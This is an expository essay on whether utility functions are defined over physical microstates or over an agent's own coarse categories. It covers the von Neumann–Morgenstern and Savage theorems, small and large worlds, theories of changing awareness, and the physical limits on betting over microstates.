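# Utility functions, microstates and the categories agents use: what real agents can be said to prefer

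## What a utility function is defined over

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might end up with, with higher numbers for things the agent likes better. Expected utility theory extends this to choices under uncertainty by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products for each option. The option to choose is the one with the largest sum. *Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, lists uses of the theory ranging from explaining the demand for insurance to saying what it is to choose rationally. Anyone who applies the theory must first decide what kinds of things the utility function assigns numbers to.

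If an animal prefers food to no food, its utility function might be defined over those two categories or over arrangements of particles. A full physical description of the animal and its surroundings would specify an arrangement of particles without mentioning food. The animal plainly acts on something like the distinction between food and no food, but that distinction may have no simple counterpart in physics. An arrangement of particles includes every detail, but no animal has ever perceived a complete arrangement or chosen between two of them.

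A microstate is a complete physical description of a system, down to its smallest parts. A macrostate is a set of microstates grouped by a few large-scale properties, such as temperature and volume. The molecules in a litre of air, for example, can be arranged in a vast number of ways while the litre stays in the same macrostate. An ontology is the set of things, properties and states that an agent, or someone modelling it, uses to describe the world. A physicist's ontology contains particles and fields, while an animal's, as far as anyone can tell, contains food, warmth and predators. An outcome is whatever a theory assigns utility to, and the question is how finely to describe outcomes. "Food" resembles a macrostate because many arrangements of particles count as food, but no short list of physical quantities picks them out. What counts also depends on the animal, since eucalyptus leaves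 feed koalas but not cats.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choices under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers being dry with free hands, then being dry and carrying an umbrella, then being wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The better choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities, so those sizes need some basis in what the walker prefers.

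The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found that basis in 1944 in preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, with the probabilities given in advance, such as a 0.4 chance of a banana and a 0.6 chance of nothing. They proved a representation theorem, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, the agent is indifferent between the middle option and some lottery over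 the other two. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and otherwise C.

Continuity seems the most questionable of these, because it implies that any outcome, however bad, can be worth risking if its probability is small enough. Many people would say they wouldn't risk death for ten dollars, but according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

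The theorem then runs as follows. Start with a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery L by its expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability that L assigns to outcome oᵢ. The function is unique up to a positive linear change: if u represents the preferences, so does any u′ = au + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. The zero and the unit are therefore conventional, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and to call one outcome "twice as good" as another means nothing. Ratios between differences in utility survive every permitted change.

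The numbers come out of a calibration that anyone can carry out on paper. Suppose the animal can get a full meal, a mouthful (M) or nothing. Set the utility of the full meal, the best outcome, at 1 and that of nothing, the worst, at 0. Now offer M for certain against a lottery with some chance of the full meal and nothing otherwise, and adjust the chance until the animal is indifferent. If that happens at 0.7, then

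u(M) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Had the scale run from 10 to 30 instead, M would have received 24, which is still seven tenths of the way up.

Physiologists have done nearly this with real animals. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021), Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues let four rhesus macaques choose between pairs of options on a screen, each representing an amount of fruit juice and the probability of getting it. The amounts ranged from 0 to 0.5 millilitres for two monkeys and from 0.05 to 0.9 millilitres for the other two. Since monkeys do not choose the same way every time, the experimenters counted an animal as indifferent when it took each option half the time. Continuity requires that some mixture of a larger and a smaller reward be equivalent to an intermediate one, so they looked for such a mixture. A monkey that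 always chose the option with the largest possible drink, however small the chance of getting it, would have failed the test. All four monkeys passed, first with certain rewards and later with gambles instead.

The monkeys could still strictly violate continuity at probability steps too small for any experiment to test, as Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues acknowledge, and passing a test of continuity does not establish independence. For the present question, though, the outcome set matters more. The experimenters chose quantities of juice as the outcomes and varied amount and probability, so the utility function they recovered is defined over millilitres. Two drops of equal volume count as one outcome even if their molecules are arranged differently, and the monkeys' choices give no evidence about whether they should count as two.

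How one describes the outcomes can even decide whether an agent obeys the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. In the encyclopedia's version somebody draws one of a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket; its rival pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. Now change both options so that those 66 tickets pay nothing. What remains is $2,400 on 34 tickets against $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Their choice in the original problem implies

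0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0),

and their choice in the altered problem implies the reverse, so no utility function over sums of money fits both. People often defend the pattern by pointing out that it is worse to get nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 than to get nothing when the odds were poor all along. If that is right, "nothing" names two outcomes with two utilities, and the contradiction disappears. The axioms themselves do not settle whether to split the outcome in this way.

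Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the set of outcomes and the probabilities as given. Thoma observes that their theorem is compatible with any interpretation of the probabilities, which may be objective chances or an agent's degrees of belief, as long as whoever applies the theorem already has them. The theorem is also compatible with many kinds of outcomes. They can be bananas, cars or death, and the proof would be the same for a finite list of microstates, provided the agent had preferences over all the lotteries one could build from them.

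### Savage's states, consequences and acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage removed one of these inputs by deriving the probabilities from the agent's preferences (Savage 1972). He called whatever object the person is concerned about "the world", and defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out no relevant aspect. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, beside it.

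| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Preferences among acts reveal beliefs as well as desires. Suppose an agent would rather win a prize if the egg is good than win the same prize if a tossed coin lands heads. Provided the prize is worth the same to the agent either way, it must think a good egg more likely than heads. Savage laid down axioms under which comparisons of this kind fix a single probability function P over the states. They also yield a utility function u over consequences, unique up to a positive linear change as before, and the agent ranks each act f by

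U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

summing over the states s. To get this result he needed preferences over a very large stock of acts, some of which nobody could perform.

In Savage's framework, utility attaches to consequences, which he suggested one might call "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". This seems to let the animal have a utility function without having preferences over microstates. The states can be microstates of its surroundings, the consequences can be "fed" and "hungry", and each act can map every microstate to one of the two. The animal is then uncertain about the microstate, but its preferences are over its own categories. No microstate has a utility by itself, just as the state "rotten" has none in the omelet problem, because the consequence depends on what the cook does with the egg.

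Savage also saw how states become finer while consequences stay the same. A cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage replied that there are then four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten, and one rotten egg may or may not be enough to spoil the omelet. He thought this repair would work in general, though he granted that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. Repeating it enough times pushes the states towards complete physical descriptions.

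Using microstates as the states raises two difficulties. First, somebody has to specify, for every microstate, whether a given act leaves the animal fed, so the old puzzle about food and particles comes up again in defining the function f. Second, the set of states cannot simply be the set of ways the whole universe might be. Savage included "the exact and entire past, present, and future history of the universe" among his examples of what a person might be uncertain about, but he distrusted it as too vague to serve as the one world for every problem. His framework also requires every act to be possible in every state, but a complete history of the universe includes what the agent does and so rules out everything else the agent might have done.

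### What people put in the outcome slot

Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, match Savage's consequences to the "goods" of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and an economist who models a shopper assigns utility to goods. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, complained in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021) that economists and AI researchers justify their models with theorems about outcomes an agent can bet on, but then define utility over complete states of the world that nobody can observe, or over whole histories of such states. Some use the states of a Markov decision process, a model in which an environment passes from state to state in response to an agent's actions. One can also assign utility to observations or, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did, to propositions.

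The domain of a utility function limits what an agent can care about. A utility function over the state of the world at the end of the day cannot distinguish food that an animal found from food that it stole if both leave the same state behind, but a function over histories can. A function over observations alone must give a real meal and a perfect imitation the same value.

Whether one of these is correct depends partly on what one takes utility to be. Thoma distinguishes realists, who think it measures something psychological, such as the strength of a desire, from constructivists, who think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. A constructivist can say that the monkeys' utility function is defined over millilitres of juice because those are what the monkeys chose between, and that there is nothing further to find out. A realist will want to know what the monkeys were after,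 and may suspect that volume was just a good proxy for it in that laboratory.

Must the outcomes in a utility function be microstates? And what happens to the utility function if no lottery over microstates matches the bet the agent wants to make? The wording comes from Edouard Harris, who suggested in a 2021 comment on johnswentworth's post that real agents' utility functions are often defined over "wrong" ontologies, so that no lottery over microstates is "an exact fit".

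A utility function defined over microstates may not fit the animal's calibration. At the point of indifference, the animal faces a 0.7 chance of a full meal and a 0.3 chance of nothing. To rewrite this bet as a lottery over microstates, one must divide the 0.7 among all the arrangements of particles in which the animal gets its meal, and the 0.3 among those in which it gets nothing. The bet doesn't determine how to divide either total, so a vast number of lotteries over microstates are equally consistent with it. If for some arrangements there is no fact about whether they contain a meal, then even the totals have no exact meaning at the level of particles.

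## Outcomes coarser than microstates

That many lotteries over microstates fit the animal's bet does no harm if the animal doesn't care which arrangement of particles its meal comes in. To make that precise, take a function φ that assigns each microstate ω to exactly one category, such as "warm" or "cold". A function of this kind is a coarse-graining. Suppose that the agent is indifferent between any two microstates in the same category, and that a utility function v gives each category a number. Then every microstate has a utility as well,

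u(ω) = v(φ(ω)).

A lottery over microstates also induces a lottery over categories. If p(ω) is the probability of microstate ω, the probability q(c) of category c is the sum of p(ω) over the microstates in c. Both lotteries have the same expected utility, because one can sort the microstates by category before adding them up:

Σ p(ω) u(ω) = Σ over categories c of [v(c) × the sum of p(ω) for ω in c]
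= Σ q(c) v(c).

An agent might assign utility 1 to two warm microstates, 1 and 2, and utility 0 to two cold ones, 3 and 4. One lottery gives the four microstates the probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2), and another gives them (0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0). Every microstate's probability differs between the lotteries, but both give a 0.6 chance of warmth, so both have an expected utility of 0.6 and the agent is indifferent between them. With a continuum of microstates, the sums become integrals, and φ must be regular enough for each category to have a probability.

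An agent can therefore have a utility function over microstates without knowing what a microstate is. Since u contains no information about the agent's tastes that v lacks, a modeler can work with v alone. This assumes that φ exists, which may be false for categories that physics does not determine.

In the experiments with monkeys and fruit juice, φ maps each arrangement of molecules to a volume of juice. A monkey presumably also cares whether its juice has spoiled, but volume is still an adequate outcome if nothing else the monkeys care about varied between trials.

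### When details inside a category matter

Consider the outcome "I eat mushrooms". Suppose a pleasant dish of mushrooms is worth 10 and a poisoning is worth −1000. If the mushrooms come from a shop and are certain to be safe, the outcome is worth 10. If the eater forages for them and runs a 5% risk of poisoning, it is worth

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1000) = −40.5.

The same category covers both foraged and shop-bought mushrooms, and no single utility works for both. An eater who assigns the category a utility of 10 will forage to save money, while one who assigns it −40.5 will refuse good mushrooms from the shop.

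In general, the value of a category is an average over its details. Write P_a(ω | c) for the probability of microstate ω given that the agent performs act a and ends up in category c. The value of c under that act is

U_a(c) = Σ P_a(ω | c) u(ω),

summing over the microstates in c. One number v(c) can replace this average only if the average is the same for every act that might bring c about. This is the stability condition on coarse outcomes.

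The condition can hold because the agent is indifferent within the category, as with the four microstates above, or because the agent cares about the details but has no act that changes their proportions. An animal that moves into the sun makes itself warm, but it can't select one warm arrangement of molecules over another. Even if it preferred some of these arrangements, it would face much the same mixture of them whatever it did, so the average would stay the same. The choice between the shop and the forest, by contrast, changes the mixture of safe and poisonous mushrooms.

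Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, uses this second possibility to define classical utilities. In his example, the outcome "rich" covers "very rich" and "moderately rich". The agent's utilities are classical if the value of "rich" is the expected value of these two outcomes, calculated with one fixed probability measure over the finer outcomes. Because the measure is fixed, the weights cannot depend on the act, which is a substantial restriction. Someone who gets rich from a lottery ticket is more likely to be very rich than someone who gets rich from dentistry, so a person choosing between the lottery and dentistry would need different weights for each.

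Splitting the category by what happens to the eater repairs it better than splitting it by where the mushrooms came from. Valuing "bought mushrooms" at 10 and "foraged mushrooms" at −40.5 gives the right answer for the two acts above, but "foraged mushrooms" fails the stability condition too. An expert forager might run a risk of only 0.1%, which would make her foraged mushrooms worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1000 = 8.99. "Eats mushrooms and stays well" is worth 10 and "eats mushrooms and is poisoned" is worth −1000, whoever picked them. The agent then needs a probability of poisoning for each act, because the risk is no longer included in the utilities.

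An agent may also leave the category whole and accept some error. Let ε be the largest amount by which utility varies within any one category, and let v(c) be any number between the lowest and the highest utility in c. Write V(a) for the coarse expected utility of act a, that is, the sum of v(c) weighted by the probability of each category. Since the utility of every microstate lies within ε of the number for its category, V(a) lies within ε of the true expected utility EU(a). The errors for two acts a and b may point in opposite directions, so

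EU(a) − EU(b) ≥ V(a) − V(b) − 2ε.

If V(a) exceeds V(b) by more than 2ε, the right-hand side is positive and a really is the better act. Setting each v(c) at the midpoint of its category's utility range halves the error, so a difference of more than ε is enough.

Suppose warm microstates have utilities between 0.9 and 1 and cold ones between 0 and 0.1, so that ε is 0.1, and the agent uses 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold". It can trust its preference for a 0.8 chance of warmth over a 0.5 chance, because the difference of 0.3 exceeds 2ε. It can't be sure that a 0.6 chance is better than a 0.5 chance. If the act with the 0.6 chance leads to the worst warm and cold microstates and the other act leads to the best, their true expected utilities are 0.54 and 0.55, and the coarse calculation ranks them in the wrong order.

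For the mushrooms, ε is 1010 and the bound is useless, because it depends only on the worst case in each category, however improbable. A better bound separates out some exceptional microstates, whose total probability is at most δ under every act in question. If utility differs from v by at most M in those microstates and by at most ε in the rest, the error for one act is at most ε + δM. With v = 10, ε = 0, δ = 0.05 and M = 1010, the bound is 50.5, exactly the difference between 10 and −40.5. A rare detail is safe to ignore only if its probability multiplied by its effect on utility is small.

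### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage called the limited description that a person uses for one decision a small world, and the more detailed description behind it the grand world. In the small world of his omelet problem, "six-egg omelet" is a final result with a fixed utility. In the grand world, the omelet may delight the guests or give one of them an allergic reaction, depending on facts that the cook has left out. By Savage's definition, something that yields different consequences in different states is an act, so a consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, and its utility is an expected utility.

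This makes it possible for a small world to satisfy Savage's axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. Imagine a farmer who thinks a cold winter exactly as likely as a mild one. She can win a stack of firewood, which is worth more to her in the cold:

| | Cold winter | Mild winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firewood | 7 | 10 |
| No firewood | 1 | 8 |

A bet that pays firewood if the winter is cold has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5. A bet that pays firewood if the winter is mild has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, so she prefers the first. Someone who describes her problem with only two consequences, "firewood" and "no firewood", and uses Savage's method to infer her beliefs from her bets will conclude that she thinks a cold winter is more likely than a mild one.

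The observer can calculate the probability that her bets suggest. A spinner that pays firewood with probability s, whatever the weather, is worth 8.5s + 4.5(1 − s) to her. When s is 0.75, this equals 7.5, the value to her of a bet that pays firewood only in a cold winter. All her choices between bets on firewood fit a probability of 0.75 for a cold winter and utilities of 1 and 0 for the two consequences. If the small world includes the spinner, which provides the arbitrarily unlikely events that Savage's theorem needs, her preferences there satisfy all of his axioms. Yet her actual probability is 0.5. Firewood adds 6 to her utility in a cold winter and 2 in a mild one, and the observer can infer from her bets only the ratio of each gain multiplied by its probability, which is 0.5 × 6 to 0.5 × 2, or three to one.

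As long as she bets for firewood, the mistake is invisible and does no harm. It would matter if the observer advised her on a bet that pays 20 in a mild winter and loses 10 in a cold one, in money that she values equally in any weather. If the probability of a cold winter is 0.5, the bet is worth 5 and she should accept it. At 0.75, it appears to be worth −2.5. So even if an agent's choices over coarse outcomes obey the axioms perfectly, the outcomes may be too coarse for its utilities and probabilities to mean what they seem to mean.

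Savage didn't think one could avoid the problem by working in the grand world from the start. His son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), cites his father's remark that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess on that principle, and explains that his father meant the axiomatic approach for small worlds, where one can list in advance every situation that might come up. An earlier paper by the economist Ken Binmore, *Making decisions in large worlds*, recalls that Savage used two proverbs to draw the contrast. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one you have to cross some bridges when you come to them.

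Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, turns this into an argument against Bayesianism, by which he means the doctrine that Savage's theory is the rational way to decide in all circumstances. The axioms require only that decisions be consistent with each other, not that the resulting probabilities be accurate. On his reading, Savage valued consistency because people can use it to test their gut feelings. A decision-maker asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent, giving more weight to those she is more confident in. She has a single set of prior probabilities only after this adjustment, and Bayes' rule then merely saves her from remembering each adjusted opinion separately. Savage did something similar when he revised his answers to Allais's problem after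 finding that they violated his own axioms.

Alice can finish this exercise only if she can survey everything she might learn. In a large world she can't, so an event she never considered may surprise her. Binmore calls such an event a "black swan", a term he borrows from Nassim Taleb. He concludes that Bayesian decision theory is as good a modelling tool as any, but that rationality requires it only in small worlds. He compares people who apply it everywhere to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for triangles that cover a large part of the globe.

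Binmore writes mostly about probabilities, but the argument also applies to utilities. The utility someone assigns to "I eat mushrooms" is an average over the details she has thought of. If she has never heard that poisonous species can look like edible ones, her average doesn't include poisoning, however consistent her preferences are.

One reply is that decision theory never needed the large world. Gaifman and Liu, whose system needs far fewer imaginary acts than Savage's, hold that a subjective decision theory should handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. They were trying to make Savage's system more realistic, not to answer Binmore, but on their view every practical problem is already small. This is a fair defence of the theory's purpose, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because a shopper considering two options and four consequences may still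 have overlooked the poison.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, suggests a more useful answer. He sees small worlds as things people construct, and an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares the problem at hand to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. On this account, there is no boundary beyond which the theory fails, because the comparison can be more convincing in some cases than in others.

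The error bound is one way to tell how good the analogy is. If ε + δM is small compared with the difference between the options, the coarse ranking is correct even though the agent has left out almost everything about the world. Binmore's own comparison supports this. Surveyors can use Euclid's geometry on a round earth because they know how large the error gets over a given distance. They know this from the size of the earth, whereas an agent who has not thought of some possibility has no value for δ or M. The reply to Binmore therefore works where there are independent grounds to think the neglected details are harmless, as there are for the positions of individual air molecules in a warm room, but it fails for his main example, the credit crunch of 2007–2008.

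### When the categories change

Another way to answer Binmore is to allow the small world to change. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes models of learning that stay open to new concepts, and Dietrich provides a theorem for preferences. He replaces Savage's single set of states and single set of consequences with a pair of sets for each context the agent may be in. His example is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner may never think of a tsunami, or may think of one without distinguishing whether it comes from the east or the west. The planner's concepts leave something out in the first case and are too coarse in the second, and outcomes can have either defect too.

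Formally, each outcome the agent conceives is a set of finer, "objective" outcomes, just as a category is a set of microstates. The agent need not think of it as a set. Dietrich remarks that someone can conceive the outcome "having close friends" while unaware of the infinitely many finer outcomes it covers. The states, however, must be fine enough to determine the outcomes. Suppose an act makes the agent rich or poor depending on a coin toss. If the agent's states don't include the result of the toss, the act can't be described in the agent's own terms, and the theory makes no prediction about it.

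Dietrich's six axioms extend Savage's across contexts. One of them generalizes the sure-thing principle, according to which a preference between two acts depends only on the states where they differ. In his version, if two acts have the same result whenever it doesn't rain, the preference between them must not depend on whether the agent distinguishes one kind of dry weather or seventeen. Given his background assumption that the agent's outcomes and states can vary independently, he proves that preferences satisfy the six axioms if and only if the agent maximizes expected utility within every context and follows three rules when the context changes:

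1. The utilities of outcomes that the agent still conceives undergo at most a positive linear change.
2. The probabilities of events that the agent still conceives are all multiplied by a common factor.
3. Enough events, such as sequences of tosses of a fair coin, have the same probability in every context for one to divide the world into arbitrarily unlikely pieces.

If there is only one context, the first two rules have no work to do and the theorem reduces to Savage's.

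First, an agent may discover a new outcome. The animal described earlier assigned a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 0.7 to a mouthful and 1 to a full meal. If it discovers feasts and puts a feast at 1 and a full meal at 0.5, rule 1 requires the mouthful to move to 0.35, because it must remain seven tenths of the way from nothing to a full meal. The animal still accepts and refuses the same bets among the three old outcomes. Rule 1 does not determine where on the scale the feast belongs.

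An agent can easily break this rule. Dietrich describes one that sorts the numbers from 0 to 100 into intervals and uses the rank of each interval as its utility. If the intervals run from 0 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 50 and 50 to 100, their utilities are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent will then exchange the second interval for a lottery between the top and bottom intervals if the chance of the top one is more than one third. If it splits the third interval at 30, the top interval's utility rises to 5, and the agent will make the same exchange at any chance above one quarter, even though the third interval is not part of the exchange.

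When an agent splits the outcome "I eat mushrooms" into "I eat bought mushrooms" and "I eat foraged mushrooms", all other outcomes keep their relative utilities, and the probabilities stay the same if the states do. But the axioms don't require any connection between the values of the two new outcomes and the value of the old one. An agent may have valued the old outcome at 10 and then value the new ones at 5 and −40, both lower than the original. Dietrich calls the same mismatch a dominance violation when it arises from merging two outcomes into one. It can arise because an agent who conceives only of the broader outcome isn't aware of the more specific ones it covers.

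His classical utilities exclude such cases. If four fifths of the mushrooms are bought and one fifth foraged, at the values given earlier, the undivided outcome must be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40.5) = −0.1. But Dietrich finds it hard to see how an agent could evaluate an outcome by details it is unaware of, and he offers no axioms that would require this. He points to a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker that might supply them. Richard Jeffrey's theory of propositions rests on the same theorem.

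Even agents who follow all three rules may have no single utility scale that covers every context. Suppose that in one context an agent prefers an apple to a pear by exactly as much as a fig to a plum. In a second context it prefers the apple to the pear by as much as a walnut to an acorn. In a third it prefers the fig to the plum by twice as much as the walnut to the acorn. Any two contexts share only two outcomes, and a linear change can always match two utilities to another two in the same order, so rule 1 is satisfied. Yet no one function fits all three contexts, because the fig's advantage over the plum would have to be both equal to the walnut's advantage over the acorn and twice as large. A single scale is possible if every context includes the same two outcomes, one better than the other, because these fix the zero and the unit. For example, an animal that always distinguishes a meal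 from nothing could keep one scale however much its other categories changed.

An agent who obeys the axioms may prefer one act to another in one context and reverse that preference in a second, even if each act has the same complete physical description in both. Dietrich gives an example of how beliefs can produce such a reversal. Someone who considers separately whether each of two countries will attack the other may find both attacks unlikely, and so think war unlikely, yet find it likely when thinking simply of "war". The axioms allow this because they require stability only where the agent's own concepts are the same. Such an agent has a well-defined utility function over categories in each context, but may have no lasting ranking of the underlying physical possibilities that a utility function over microstates could represent. Dietrich defines preferences over the agent's own categories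 because he thinks the objects of preference should be things the agent can conceive.

Rule 2 resembles "reverse Bayesianism", a result that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published in 2013. In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent rules out some possibilities and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, the agent discovers a new possibility and lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion to make room for it. Suppose a walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, and then learns that hail exists. If she gives hail 0.1, rain falls to 0.54 and dry weather to 0.36, and the ratio between them is still three to two. If she later rules out hail, Bayes' rule restores her original probabilities.

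Unlike Dietrich's model, Karni and Vierø's starts from acts and defines a state as a function that assigns an outcome to each act. Two acts and two possible outcomes therefore give four states. Discovering a new outcome adds states, so a third outcome would bring the total to nine, because each act could then lead to any of three outcomes. If the agent instead discovers a third act, the original four states are refined, each splitting in two according to which outcome the new act would produce. According to Dietrich, Karni and Vierø also assume lotteries with known probabilities and hold the fineness of outcomes fixed, and they find that only probabilities need revision. Dietrich makes neither assumption, allowing outcomes to split and merge, and finds that utilities may need revision too.

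Binmore handles discoveries differently. After a black swan, his Alice keeps her old probabilities for the events she already had and gives the new ones a lower and an upper probability. He illustrates this with an urn that holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. If Alice has a probability only for red, her lower and upper probabilities for white are 0 and 2/3. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) takes a weighted average of the two probabilities and argues for equal weights, which here gives 1/3.

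He also doubts that a discovery should always leave the old odds unchanged. He asks whether Alice might sensibly reverse her view of which of two events is more likely when her set of states changes. Dietrich's axioms and reverse Bayesianism both forbid this for events that she continues to conceive in the same terms. Suppose Alice has a stomach ache and blames the milk rather than the mushrooms, which she checked in a field guide. If she then learns of a stomach virus, it seems reasonable to reduce the probabilities of both explanations by the same proportion. If instead it occurs to her for the first time that the guide might be unreliable, the mushrooms should become more suspect relative to the milk. Dietrich's rule allows that, because she has now split each of her old states according to whether the guide is reliable, which leaves no old states for the rule to apply to. But the rule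 also doesn't determine what her new probabilities should be.

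## Whether a bet on a microstate can be built

The warm and cold microstates in the last section had exact probabilities, such as 0.5 for microstate 1 and 0.1 for microstate 2. To offer such a lottery over the microstates of a real object, somebody would have to name the microstates, produce each one with its stated probability, and find out which had occurred. For its utilities to be exact, the agent would also have to compare these lotteries with unlimited precision. An agent may have preferences about lotteries that nobody could offer, but it helps to know first which lotteries could be offered.

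### Naming and preparing a microstate

Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, relates an object's entropy S to the number W of microstates that fit its large-scale properties, with k equal to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The standard entropy of liquid water is 69.9 joules per mole per kelvin at 25 °C, and a mole of water weighs 18 grams. One gram therefore has an entropy of 3.88 joules per kelvin, and

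ln W = 3.88 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.8 × 10²³.

So a gram of water has about e^(2.8×10²³) microstates. Naming one takes log₂ W = 2.8 × 10²³ / ln 2 ≈ 4 × 10²³ bits. That is 12 bits per molecule, and the whole name would fill five billion ten-terabyte drives. A cleverer naming scheme could shorten fewer than one name in a thousand by more than ten bits, because if full names have n bits, there are fewer than 2^(n−10) strings that short.

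Some lotteries over microstates are still easy to describe. One is "every microstate that fits a gram of water at 25 °C, with equal probability", which doesn't require naming each microstate. But offering this lottery can't reveal whether an agent prefers one of those microstates to another. That requires lotteries that favour particular microstates, and nearly all of these have descriptions too long to write down.

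Even after naming a microstate, nobody could produce it by ordinary means. Someone who heats a gram of water and pours it into a glass sets its temperature and shape, but the molecules could still be in any of a vast number of arrangements. Liouville's theorem explains why a more ingenious sequence of pushes and pulls would do no better. In classical mechanics, a microstate is a point in phase space, which has one dimension for each position and momentum coordinate of each particle. The microstates the water might be in form a cloud of these points. According to the theorem, the cloud keeps its volume as the particles move, so outside forces can change its shape but can't shrink it to a single point.

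Quantum mechanics leads to the same conclusion. An isolated system changes unitarily, so two states that a measurement could tell apart perfectly at the start can still be told apart perfectly at the end. If the water might be in any of W such states beforehand, it might be in any of W afterwards.

A refrigerator avoids this problem by heating the kitchen. The spread of possible microstates shrinks in the water and grows by at least as much in the surroundings. Removing all the entropy from a gram of water would release at least 298 × 3.88 ≈ 1,160 joules of heat into a room at 25 °C, which is what a two-kilowatt kettle uses in about 0.6 seconds, so energy is not the obstacle. But cooling brings the water towards its lowest-energy state rather than a chosen one, and ordinary ice close to absolute zero still has about a twentieth of the liquid's entropy, because its molecules freeze in disordered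 orientations. Measuring the water instead only moves the spread into the memory that stores the result, which would need 4 × 10²³ bits. If the lottery is over microstates of the whole world, the kitchen and the memory are part of that world, so the entropy cannot be moved outside it.

This is why the animal that moves into the sun can't select one warm arrangement of molecules over another, as the last section assumed.

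### Settling the bet and fixing the odds

A microstate can also serve as the event that decides a bet, as rain does when two people bet on the weather. Then nobody has to produce it, but some device has to detect it, and quantum mechanics restricts what any device can detect. Suppose an electron's spin points either up or to the right, with equal probability, and a bet pays if it points up. A spin that points right passes a test for "up" half the time, so no measurement can separate the two states reliably. The smallest possible probability of a wrong verdict is

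½(1 − √(1 − ½)) ≈ 0.15.

Measuring again doesn't help, because the first measurement changes the spin. Restricting the bet to a list of perfectly distinguishable states avoids this problem. But if the list covers the microstates of a gram of water, a bet on one of them pays with a probability of about e^(−2.8×10²³), so nobody would ever see it pay. No one can pay out a bet on something that can't be detected, though people may still care about it.

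The limit on precision applies to outcomes of any size. The animal values a mouthful at 0.7 because it is indifferent between a mouthful and a 0.7 chance of a full meal. To find that number with yes-or-no questions, an experimenter can first offer the mouthful against a 0.5 chance of the meal. The animal takes the mouthful, so the number is above 0.5. It prefers the lottery when the chance is 0.75 and the mouthful when the chance is 0.625, so the number is between 0.625 and 0.75. Each comparison halves the interval, so after n comparisons it is 2⁻ⁿ wide. No other way of choosing the questions guarantees a narrower interval, because n answers have only 2ⁿ possible patterns, and 2ⁿ intervals can cover the range from 0 to 1 only if one of them is at least 2⁻ⁿ wide.

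The blogger DRMacIver concludes in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* that the procedure never yields a utility function, only a sequence of approximations to one. Knowing the probabilities exactly wouldn't solve this. Suppose the digits of a lottery's winning chance are all 0 until a certain computer program halts, and 1 from then on. The chance is a definite number, but comparing two such lotteries may require knowing whether a program will ever halt, which no general method can determine. When two options are very close, real agents choose more or less at random, perhaps taking the better one 60% of the time. The macaques in the juice experiments were also inconsistent. Near indifference, the standard error of a choice frequency is 0.5/√N after N trials, so getting it down to 0.01 takes about 2,500 trials.

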